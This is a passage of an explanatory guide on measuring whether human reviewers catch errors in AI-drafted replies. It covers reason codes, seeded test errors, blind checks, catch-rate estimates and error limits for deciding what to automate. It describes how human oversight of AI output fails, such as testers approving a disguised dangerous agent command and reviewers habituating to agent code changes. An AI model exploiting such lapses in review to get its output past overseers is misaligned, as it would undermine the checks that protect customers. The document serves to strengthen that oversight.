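A desk can use these scores to sort edits for reading, but it should start with any edit, however small, that adds or removes a negation or changes a number, date, amount or name, rather than with the largest edits. Software can quickly find these edits, and they are more likely than the rest to be corrections of substance.

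### Finding out why reviewers made changes

The most detailed account of why support staff reject AI suggestions is Borovkov and colleagues' analysis of 9,370 rejections at T-Tech. They first used rules to sort the rejections into seven groups, based on what the system had suggested and what the operator did instead. In the largest group, with 2,065 cases, the system suggested a templated message or similar text and the operator took a different step in the support software. In the smallest, with 363 cases, the system suggested a click and the operator wrote to the customer.

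Annotators then labelled the reasons in 100 random cases from each group. The researchers weighted the results by group size, so each case from the largest group represented about 21 rejections and each case from the smallest represented fewer than four.

| Reason for rejection | Estimated share | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | 43.2% | Wrong screen or procedure; chat closed too early; latest question ignored |
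| Acceptable but rejected | 37.2% | Softer wording; an optional check; another permitted procedure |
| Missing capability or information | 6.9% | Customer sent an image; case needed a phone call; outage not shown in the software |
| Other | 12.7% | Rare patterns that form no stable group |

With 700 cases sampled this way, chance alone could shift the larger percentages by about four points in either direction. That margin does not include disagreement between annotators about which label fits.

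How to count the "missing capability" cases depends on the question. Engineers should not attribute them to the model, since a better model would not fix them. But if the system cannot open a customer's photograph of a broken phone and its reply ignores the damage, the customer still receives a wrong answer. An organisation deciding whether to automate should therefore add the 6.9% to the 43.2% and count about half of T-Tech's rejections as failures, with the "other" cases left undecided.

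T-Tech's operators could only accept a suggestion or correct it, so the researchers had to work out their reasons afterwards. The researchers recommend graded labels or standard *reason codes*, which are short labels that record why a reviewer changed or rejected a draft. The codes below adapt their categories to a support desk.

| Reason code | Example | Acceptable as drafted? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Reviewer adds a greeting or shortens the reply | Yes |
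| Optional step | Reviewer checks a second screen that the policy does not require | Yes |
| Wrong fact or policy | Draft allows 30 days for returns, and the policy allows 14 | No |
| Question missed | Draft answers one of the customer's two questions | No |
| Step missing | Draft closes the ticket before anyone issues the refund | No |
| Wrong action | Draft sends a billing case to the technical team | No |
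| Information or tool missing | System cannot open the customer's photograph | No |
| Other | Reviewer adds a few words of explanation | Decide on reading |

For each change, the desk also needs to record, yes or no, whether the fault would have mattered to the customer or the company. This identifies material errors, which the code alone does not. A wrong fact may be a misspelt product name or a wrong refund deadline that costs somebody a year's licence fee.

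The reviewer should choose the code when making the edit, because an outsider can misread the reason for it. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians who used software that drafts notes from recorded consultations. Some changed "due to" to "likely due to", or "it's not lupus" to "low suspicion for lupus". They explained that the drafts had turned a possibility into a firm diagnosis, which could mislead patients and expose the clinician to legal claims. Someone who saw only the edits could take them for changes of style.

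Even trained coders disagree about labels. In a companion study, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight coders sorted 713 edits from 200 notes using 11 codes. After training and two rounds of practice, their average agreement was 0.568 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Busy support staff with a drop-down menu will probably do no better. A desk should keep its list of labels short and have a second person recode a sample, say 50 changes a month. If the two people often disagree about whether a change was "wording" or "wrong fact", any estimate of how many changes were a matter of taste is unreliable.

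### From unchanged drafts to acceptable ones

Reason codes let the desk estimate how many drafts reviewers would have tolerated. If reviewers send 700 of 1,000 drafts unchanged and edit the other 300, the unchanged-acceptance rate is 70%. If 37% of the edits are matters of taste, as at T-Tech, another 111 drafts were acceptable. That brings the total to 811, or 81.1%, and leaves 189 that were not acceptable.

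The result depends on the 37%, however, which is T-Tech's figure and covers rejected clicks and closures as well as messages. Among coded edits to clinical notes, only 7.2% concerned language and style and 11.6% terminology, while 40% concerned tests and procedures and 27.3% medication. Even if every edit to style or terminology were a matter of taste and none overlapped, the share would be under 19%. That share of the same 300 changes would give about 56 acceptable drafts and a total of 756. A desk should therefore calculate the share from its own codes, separately for each category.

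The 70% rate does not depend on judging why reviewers made their edits, so it is harder to inflate. The 81.1% rate is a better estimate of reviewers' opinion of the drafts, but a manager keen to automate can raise it by relabelling corrections as taste. It is safest to report both, along with the number of changes that reviewers marked as material. Reviewers found 811 drafts acceptable, but that does not mean all of them were correct. One of Sharma's eye surgeons would have advised waiting two weeks before washing the hair, but left in a draft's advice to wait one because it was "not completely wrong". Some of the 700 may also contain errors that nobody noticed.

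### Patterns in the edits

The 189 unacceptable drafts in this example are seldom spread evenly, and the way they cluster often suggests a remedy.

If most of them fall in one category, the desk can hold that category back and judge the others on their own records. In the Dutch hospital, neurologists started 95% of replies from the draft and oncologists 21%, although the system used the same instructions for every specialty. A poor category is more dangerous when the software cannot recognise its cases on arrival, because the desk cannot then hold them back. Covidence, which sells software for systematic reviews of research, tested a model that discarded irrelevant studies before people screened them. The model kept 98% of the relevant studies on average but only 66% in some reviews, and the company could not predict which. It decided not to release the model.

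Edits may also come mostly from one reviewer. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, individual physicians changed an average of 1.9% to 69.3% of the words, though the vendor supplied this measure for only 960 of 7,545 notes, so the true range may differ. On a support desk, three reviewers might each see 100 delivery drafts and send 96, 94 and 50 unchanged, for a combined rate of 80%. The third reviewer may be fussy, or may be the only one who opens the courier's tracking page, so leaving that reviewer out and reporting 95% could hide real errors. The desk can find out by giving all three the same 30 drafts and checking their changes against the facts.

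A single missing fact can cause dozens of edits. Sharma's doctors kept converting dollars into rupees and replacing the name of one surgical technique with the name their patients knew, because nobody had told the system that it was writing for patients in India. At T-Tech, the researchers suspected that up to about 26% of rejections arose because the software had trimmed or badly assembled the case history before the model received it. One repair can prevent a whole group of edits or rejections with the same cause, but the desk then has to restart its count.

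Averages can also hide whether reviewers polish drafts or replace them. If reviewers leave 80 drafts alone and completely rewrite 20, the average normalised distance is 0.2. It is also 0.2 if they change a fifth of the words in all 100. In the first case, the 20 may belong to a kind of case that the system does not understand, and the desk should look for something that sets them apart on arrival. In the second, the drafts probably share a fault of tone or length, which changing the instructions might fix. Sharma's doctors partly fit the first pattern. They left 110 of 144 drafts untouched, and when they seriously disagreed with one, they usually deleted it and started again. A chart of how many drafts fall at each distance shows the difference.

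### How far people agree with each other

Reviewers would edit some drafts even if the drafts were as good as a colleague's work, because competent people differ. Covidence reports that human reviewers agree only about 80% of the time when screening studies for inclusion in a review. A system as good as either of two such reviewers would match the other's decisions about 80% of the time, so neither the system nor a human colleague would meet a target of 95% agreement.

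This limit applies most directly to silent shadow mode, where the person and the system answer independently. In draft mode, acceptance can be higher, because a reviewer may accept a good enough draft even if they would have answered differently. Reviewers could therefore accept 95% of drafts unchanged in work where two people answering independently would agree 80% of the time. Some of the 15-point difference reflects reasonable tolerance, and some may reflect inattention.

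In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), Dartmouth researchers estimated how much editing AI drafts of written replies would save clinicians. They compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently, using a second model to match the content sentence by sentence, and did not observe any actual editing. *Precision* is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and *recall* is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The researchers treated the average of the two as the expected reduction in editing.

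| Source of the draft | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with guidance on themes | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Another clinician | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

By this measure, the best AI drafts and a colleague's reply would each reduce editing by about a quarter. The AI draft covered more of what the clinician wanted to write than the colleague's reply did, but the clinician would have to delete the four-fifths of its content that did not match. The human comparison is based on 40 partly synthetic messages, each answered by three experts. The method also overstates real editing, since clinicians may leave in a harmless sentence they would not have written themselves.

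The kind of mismatch matters more than the total. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special guidance or training did so in 2%. Those models gave medical assessments in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's account of the study describes a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. An overlap score would not distinguish this substantive difference from a difference of taste between colleagues.

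Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content. The team has not yet measured how long the editing takes, so a desk should not adopt 30% as a threshold.

An organisation can measure its own limit on reviewer agreement by having two experienced people judge the same drafts separately. Raw agreement can overstate how consistent they are. If each accepts 90 of 100 drafts at random, they will agree on about 82 (81 that both accept and one that both reject). If two reviewers with those acceptance rates agree on 84, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.11, so their judgements are hardly more consistent than guesswork.

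Clear standards can reduce the disagreement. T-Tech's trained evaluators score whole conversations from 0 to 100 on a detailed form, with set deductions for faults such as misinformation or a missed identity check. When three evaluators independently scored the same chat, their consistency was about 0.8, where 1 means identical scores. Policy can settle other differences. One of Sharma's surgeons observed that some colleagues tell patients to return the day after surgery and others say the following week, but that a hospital would want them all to give the same answer. Until the hospital chooses one, reviewers will keep correcting drafts that another reviewer would have sent, however much the system improves.

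## Testing whether unchanged drafts were correct

The edits in the log show only the errors reviewers noticed. To find out how many they missed, an organisation has to measure its *catch rate*, the share of materially wrong drafts that reviewers correct before use. Published figures range from about one in seven to nearly nine in ten, so an organisation cannot safely assume a figure for its own staff.

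### How often reviewers miss errors

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, twenty primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages apiece, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained serious faults. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that one misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

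PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four. Even so, 75% said afterwards that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% said they trusted them.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since about 67% missed the fault, roughly a quarter must have changed something else in the draft and left the fault in. An organisation that rechecks only unchanged drafts will therefore overlook errors in some edited ones.

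The simulation was small, and the physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient depended on the replies. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Physicians using a better system might therefore catch an even smaller share of its faults.

Experience makes reviewers less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI system's rating. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and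 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

The lowest catch rate comes from software development. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for the user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well users check them. The company therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The researchers had changed only the text on the screen, so approving the request did not run the dangerous command.

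Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the permission requests with an automated check by default, so a low catch rate supported its argument. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this would normally make people more careful.

The company also reports that testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is weaker evidence than the overall rate, because the company does not report how many testers saw the command late or whether it chose the moment at random. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

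Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar decline in real work. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' proposed changes to public software projects over seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

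Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they did not measure code quality, so they cannot rule out that the agents improved. A reviewer who rightly finds fewer faults will also approve more and comment less. Similarly, if a support desk accepts a growing share of drafts unchanged over three months, the drafts may have improved or the reviewers may be checking them less carefully.

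There is also evidence of effective review. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, which implies a catch rate of about 88%. Errors were so common in those notes that reviewers had good reason to keep reading closely. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

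Whether a reviewer catches an error can depend as much on the kind of error as on the reviewer. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. In fact, the researchers had written the suggestions and planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong type of emission, and only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference.

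Beck and colleagues also found that participants flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure. A support desk discourages corrections in the same way when staff can send a draft with one click but must rewrite the text and choose a reason code to change it. The desk should make corrections as quick as possible, for example by letting staff return a draft as "wrong" and fill in the details later.

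People can also be careful with one kind of work and careless with another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without close review. The sample was not random and the answers are self-reported, but people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable. An organisation therefore needs to measure the catch rate separately for each category it hopes to automate.

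### How one acceptance rate fits very different error rates

Let *e* be the share of drafts with a material error, *d* the catch rate, and *p* the share of sound drafts that reviewers edit as a matter of taste. Reviewers send two kinds of draft unchanged: sound drafts that they have no wish to reword, and faulty drafts whose errors they miss. The unchanged-acceptance rate is therefore

(1 − *e*)(1 − *p*) + *e*(1 − *d*).

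Suppose two support desks each produce 1,000 drafts, and reviewers at both edit 5% of the correct drafts for taste. At desk A, 6% of drafts contain a material error, and reviewers catch a third of these. At desk B, 2% of drafts do, and reviewers catch 90%.

| Out of 1,000 drafts | Desk A | Desk B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a material error | 60 | 20 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 20 | 18 |
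| Errors that reach customers | 40 | 2 |
| Sound drafts edited for taste | 47 | 49 |
| Drafts sent unchanged | 933 | 933 |

Reviewers at both desks accept 93.3% of drafts unchanged, though desk A's system makes three times as many errors as desk B's and 20 times as many reach its customers. Even perfect reason codes would barely distinguish the desks, because reviewers record 20 genuine corrections at one and 18 at the other. The counts are close because desk B's reviewers catch a much larger share of a smaller number of errors.

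If both desks drop the review, the errors that reach customers rise from 40 to 60 at desk A and from 2 to 20 at desk B. Errors rise by half at desk A and tenfold at desk B, but desk A's proportional rise is smaller only because its reviewers were catching a smaller share of the errors. The smaller rise therefore doesn't show that desk A is the better candidate for automation.

The formula assumes that a reviewer who misses an error leaves the draft unchanged, but many of Biro's physicians missed errors and still edited the draft. If reviewers reword 5% of the faulty drafts they fail to correct, desk A's rate falls by 0.2 percentage points, so the assumption makes little difference here. It would matter more if reviewers edited more of these drafts.

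### What review times can reveal

The log already records how long each reviewer spent on each draft, and a very short time is evidence that the reviewer did not check it. At 250 words a minute, a 200-word reply takes 48 seconds to read, so a reviewer who sends it after four seconds has not read it or compared it with the customer's account.

A longer review time does not prove that the reviewer checked anything, and people may look at a table for a minute and still misunderstand the rule. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong suggestion and 55 on screens with a correct one. They also averaged 55 seconds whether their own answer was right or wrong.

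The help desk must also measure the time reviewers spend reading a draft, rather than the time since the ticket arrived. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time between the opening of a proposed change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. Most of that time was probably waiting, since a reviewer is unlikely to spend half a day reading one change. A help desk that counts from the ticket's arrival would include waiting time too, and would record its busiest reviewers as its most thorough.

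Whether the reviewer opened the page that contains the answer is a better sign of checking than reading time. For example, a reviewer can verify a reply about a late parcel only on the courier's tracking page. If a reviewer sent 90 delivery drafts and opened that page for 12 of them, the other 78 acceptances are weak evidence that the dates were right. The desk can exclude these and any impossibly fast acceptances from its evidence, or check them separately. It should not announce a minimum reading time, because staff will learn to wait that long before accepting a draft.

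### Seeding known errors

A *seeded error* is a known fault that the organisation places in a draft to measure the catch rate, and intercepts before it can do harm. Airports have long used this method to test baggage screeners. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*.

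A support desk can adapt the method as follows.

1. **Collect realistic faults.** The best sources are errors that the system has already made, in offline tests, silent runs, past corrections and complaints. The set should include omissions and misapplied rules as well as wrong dates.
2. **Have someone outside the review team prepare the drafts.** This person takes a sound draft, introduces one fault, and stores both versions with a note of what a correct edit would be.
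3. **Block delivery before showing the draft.** The software marks the case so that the send button only records the reviewer's decision. If the block fails for any reason, the software must show the sound draft instead.
4. **Return the real case to a reviewer.** Once the reviewer has decided, the software reveals the test and restores the sound draft, which somebody then reviews in the ordinary way. Airport officers likewise have to examine the bag again without the added picture.
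5. **Record what happened to the fault.** A reviewer who shortens the greeting but leaves the wrong refund deadline has missed the error. One who rejects the whole draft has stopped it, though perhaps for another reason.

The desk should test the block with its own email addresses before using customers' cases. A reviewer could still deliver the text by copying it into another program, so the desk must also consider ways around the send button. Invented cases are safer than real ones when a delay or a leak could hurt someone, as with messages about chest pain.

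The Houston Forensic Science Center uses invented cases to test its analysts. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division creates evidence with known answers, gives it a fictitious suspect and a plausible offence, and submits it through the police property room. From 2015 to 2018 the division submitted 973 such cases, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests. A support desk could do the same using a few test accounts with believable order histories.

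Disguising the seeded errors matters because people may behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* gives this as one reason openly declared tests may overstate forensic analysts' accuracy. The desk can tell staff that it seeds errors, as airports do, without telling them when. The ICO's *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as a way to ensure that reviewers' input is meaningful. In its work on recruitment tools, the ICO found that most employers believed people were making the decisions when in practice the tools were making them alone.

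Airports typically add threats to between 1% and 4% of bags. At 3%, a desk with 300 delivery drafts a week would seed nine a week, or 72 in eight weeks. That is enough to give a rough estimate for the team, but five reviewers would see only about 14 each. Buser and colleagues found that each officer needed about 100 tests before the results distinguished reasonably well between officers, and more before an employer could fairly use them to make decisions about individuals. The desk should therefore not use a reviewer's score on 14 drafts in an appraisal.

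Seeding can also raise the catch rate it is meant to measure. If 1% of a desk's drafts contain a natural error and the desk seeds errors in another 3%, reviewers see four times as many errors and may become more alert. Immediate feedback has a similar effect. The added alertness is useful while the review continues, but the measured catch rate may be higher than the rate before seeding began.

### From corrections to an error rate

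Reviewers correct only the errors they catch, so the share of drafts with a genuine correction, *c*, equals *e* × *d*. Dividing by the catch rate gives the error rate:

*e* = *c* ÷ *d*.

At desk A, reviewers made genuine corrections to 20 of 1,000 drafts, or 2%. If they also caught 10 of 30 seeded errors, the catch rate is one third, so the estimated error rate is 2% ÷ ⅓ = 6%. The 2% excludes seeded drafts because the desk added their errors itself.

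Both numbers in the division are uncertain. The table gives approximate 95% ranges for three cases, each with 1,000 ordinary drafts.

| Genuine corrections | Seeded errors caught | Catch rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 of 30 | 33% (19% to 51%) | 6% (3.1% to 11.7%) |
| 20 | 100 of 300 | 33% (28% to 39%) | 6% (3.8% to 9.5%) |
| 18 | 27 of 30 | 90% (74% to 97%) | 2% (1.2% to 3.2%) |

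The first and third rows show desks A and B. Their acceptance rates were identical, but their ranges barely overlap, even with only 30 seeded errors each. Using ten times as many seeded errors narrows desk A's range only moderately, because the estimate still depends on 20 genuine corrections. Narrowing it much further would require more ordinary drafts as well.

The calculation becomes unreliable when the catch rate is low. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, the desk multiplies its corrections by 1.1. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it multiplies them by more than seven, and any mistake in counting the corrections grows by the same factor.

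One such mistake is to count changes to sound drafts as corrections. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests. Dividing this by 13.6% would imply that 22% of the commands were dangerous, which is absurd. Most of the rejections presumably have other reasons, such as a user who wanted the task done differently. If reviewers wrongly "correct" a share *f* of sound drafts, the formula becomes

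*e* = (*c* − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*).

Suppose reviewers at a desk with a catch rate of one third record material corrections in 3% of drafts, and that this figure includes changes they make to 1% of sound drafts. The simple formula gives an error rate of 9%, and the fuller one gives 6.2%. With only 30 corrections to examine, it is easier to have a second person confirm each one and then use the simple formula.

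Statisticians call the fuller version the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on imperfect tests. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies it for AI systems that grade other systems' answers. The random error in the estimate grows in proportion to 1/(*d* − *f*), so halving *d* − *f* roughly doubles the error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the count and the measured detection rates.

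Fiedler also shows that reusing a detection rate where it does not hold can reverse a comparison. In a test of two AI models on biology questions, the grader was much better at telling right answers from wrong for one model than for the other. A calculation that applied the same detection rates to both models favoured the less accurate one with high confidence. A desk that measures its detection rate on password resets and applies it to refund disputes risks the same reversal.

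A confidence interval does not account for differences between seeded errors and natural ones. Suppose a desk seeds only swapped digits and its reviewers catch 82% of them, as in Beck's experiment. If the reviewers correct real errors in 2% of ordinary drafts, the estimated error rate is 2.4%. But if the system's real errors are mostly misapplied rules, of which reviewers catch 31%, the true rate is about 6.5%. Seeding more swapped digits would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

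The desk can reduce this problem by estimating the number of errors of each type separately. If 15 of its 20 corrections concern digits and 5 concern rules, there were probably about 18 digit errors (15 ÷ 0.82) and 16 rule errors (5 ÷ 0.31), for a total error rate of about 3.4%. Misapplied rules account for a quarter of the corrections but nearly half of the estimated errors. The calculation still cannot estimate errors of a type that reviewers never catch, because that would require dividing zero corrections by a catch rate of zero.

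Airports have the same difficulty with realism. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), officers judged that 34% of the altered images contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, officers found 79% of the real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them, and a larger share of the added pictures. Officers who did well on one test tended to do well on the other. Seeded errors may therefore be more useful for tracking whether a team is improving than for measuring its exact catch rate. Even the trend can be misleading if staff come to recognise old seeds, so the desk should keep replacing them.

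### Blind checks of unchanged drafts

A *blind check* is a second assessment by someone who does not know what the first reviewer did or whether AI was involved. It finds natural errors directly, so it does not depend on how realistic the seeded errors are.

The Houston laboratory uses a similar method for firearms evidence. Hundl and colleagues describe blind verifications, in which the laboratory hides the first examiner's notes and conclusions from the second examiner, who could see them in an ordinary verification. A manager then compares the two examiners' conclusions.

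A support desk can take a random sample of drafts that reviewers sent unchanged and mix them with replies that staff wrote unaided. It removes any AI labels and gives the checker the customer's message and the records as they stood at the time. The checker works out the right answer from those records before reading the reply. Hiding the AI's involvement prevents the checker's opinion of AI from influencing the result. In Beck's experiment, people with a more favourable view of AI missed more of its errors.

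At desk A, reviewers sent 933 of 1,000 drafts unchanged. Suppose a checker examines 200 of them and finds material errors in nine, or 4.5%. At that rate, the 933 drafts would contain about 42 errors. The checker also examines the original versions of all 67 edited drafts and finds 20 material errors, all of which reviewers had corrected. The estimated total is 62 errors in 1,000 drafts, an error rate of 6.2%, and reviewers caught 20 of them, a catch rate of 32%. The desk can estimate both rates this way without seeding errors. How many drafts it needs to check depends on the error limit it sets.

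For this calculation, the checker must judge the AI's draft, because customers would receive that draft under automation. If an edited draft still contains an error, as often happened with Biro's physicians, it counts towards the error rate but not towards the corrections.

Checkers miss errors too. To measure this, the desk can slip seeded drafts that got past the first reviewers into the checker's pile. If the checker finds 24 of 30, or 80%, the estimated 42 errors become about 53, and desk A's error rate rises from 6.2% to 7.3%. This adjustment also relies on seeds and has the same weaknesses, but it changes the result far less at a catch rate of 80% than it would at 33%.

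A checker who relies on the same source as the system will repeat any errors in that source. If a help article gives an old refund deadline, the system will quote it, the reviewer will approve it and the checker will confirm it. In at least some blind checks, the checker should therefore consult the original contract, policy or transaction record.

### Comparing drafts with independent answers

If the desk has hidden a random share of its drafts from staff, it can also compare those drafts with the replies that staff wrote on their own. This is particularly useful for finding omissions. A reviewer who reads a fluent draft about a stomach bug may never think of diabetes. A physician who starts from the patient's message might ask about thirst and rapid breathing, and a checker comparing the two replies could then see that the draft left out those questions.

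A difference between the two replies is only a reason to look more closely, since both may be acceptable or the staff member may be wrong. Someone who does not know which reply came from the AI system should decide whether either contains a material error. The desk should also check a sample of cases where the replies agree, in case both are wrong.

Suppose the desk hides 500 drafts from reviewers and finds material errors in 30 of them, or 6%. That rate doesn't depend on how carefully reviewers check drafts. Over the same period, reviewers correct material errors in 2% of the drafts they see. Because the desk chose the hidden drafts at random, about 6% of the visible drafts should also contain material errors, so reviewers are catching roughly one in three.

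If the catch rate is near 33% in both this comparison and the blind checks but 80% in seeding, the seeded errors are probably too easy to spot. The desk should then estimate the catch rate from the natural errors and base its next seeded errors on the natural ones that reviewers missed.

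## Setting the error limit and deciding each category

Once the desk has estimated a category's error rate, it has to decide how low that rate must be before it stops reviewing the category. This depends partly on cost, because review is worthwhile only if the errors it stops would cost more than the reviewers' time.

### What review saves

Let *L* be the average loss when a material error reaches a customer, including the customer's own loss. If *e* is again the error rate and *d* the catch rate, review prevents an average loss of *e* × *d* × *L* per draft. On cost alone, the desk should keep reviewing while that amount exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time per draft.

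Suppose 6% of drafts contain an error that costs $60. Reviewers currently spend $1 worth of time on each draft and catch 10% of the errors. If they took twice as long, they would catch 90%.

| Process | Review time | Loss from errors that get through | Total per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty review | $1.00 | $3.24 | $4.24 |
| Automation | None | $3.60 | $3.60 |
| Careful review | $2.00 | $0.36 | $2.36 |

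Automation saves 64 cents a draft compared with the current review, but careful review would save $1.88. A manager who compares automation only with the current review will miss the larger saving. The mistake is worse if the manager treats the correction rate as the error rate, because the less carefully reviewers read, the smaller the loss from automation appears. Hasty reviewers correct only 0.6% of drafts, which suggests that automation would lose 36 cents a draft, a tenth of the real figure.

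Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats the length of the review as a choice and assumes that the chance of finding an error rises quickly in the first minutes, then levels off. If an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, and 10 minutes to repair if caught or 10 hours if missed, checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of about 0.85%. At 6%, the best policy is to check each draft for almost 10 minutes. When the true rate is above 8.5%, a reviewer who believes it is a tenth of that saves about 12 minutes a draft, but the extra errors leave the organisation with a net loss of 33.5 minutes a draft.

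The reviewer's wage may understate the cost of review. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a congestion cost, because each minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays every case waiting behind it. This cost strengthens the case for automating simple, frequent categories when reviewers are busy.

AI drafts can still help in a category that stays under review. *The Checking Problem* (2026) concludes that an AI tool is worth using even when staff review all of its output, provided that checking the work takes much less effort than producing it, as when the tool copies fields from a document. The tool is not worth using when checking takes nearly as long as deciding, and the desk may do better to let staff write those replies unaided.

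### Why the desk also needs an absolute limit

The *error limit* is the highest rate of material errors that the organisation will accept in an automated category. The cost rule cannot set this limit alone, because it would allow more errors from the system when reviewers miss more of them. The break-even error rate is the cost of a review divided by *d* × *L*, which in the example is 3.7% with careful reviewers and 16.7% with hasty ones.

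The break-even rate also depends on *L*, which is a guess. If an error costs $600 instead of $60, the rate for careful reviewers falls to 0.37%. An average loss doesn't show how unevenly customers bear it. Of 100 customers, 99 may lose a few minutes each and one may lose the price of a year's licence.

A sensible maximum for the error limit is the error rate of staff who work without drafts, which the desk can measure on the cases where it hid the draft. The desk should then estimate how many customers would be misled at that limit. In a category with 600 replies a week, a 1% error rate means misleading about six customers a week. If the desk could not justify that to those customers, it needs a lower limit, or a separate and much lower one for the worst faults. It should write the limit down before anyone sees the results, because a manager who wants to approve a category with a 1.3% error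 rate will easily find reasons to set the limit at 1.5%.

### How many blind checks a limit requires

To compare a category's error rate with its limit, the desk blind-checks a random sample of all drafts in that category. If a reviewer edited a draft, the desk checks the original wording.

If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 drafts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a desk that finds none in 300 can say with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. In general, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after *n* drafts with no errors is the *e* that solves (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/*n*.

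Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding none does not show a treatment is harmless, and advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked. Likewise, if the checker finds only 80% of errors, 300 clean checks count as only 240, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%.

Requiring a sample with no errors can also reject categories that meet the limit. A category with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would produce at least one error in 300 checks almost four times out of five. A larger sample can contain a few errors and still give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

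| Checks | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% |
| 913 | 4 | 52% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% |

Cho and Sun (2026) prove in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* that the number of checks needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit. In their simulations with a 10% limit, 600 expert checks were enough when the true rate was 5%, but 16,300 were necessary when it was 9%. For a category just under its limit, improving the system may take less work than proving that it already passes.

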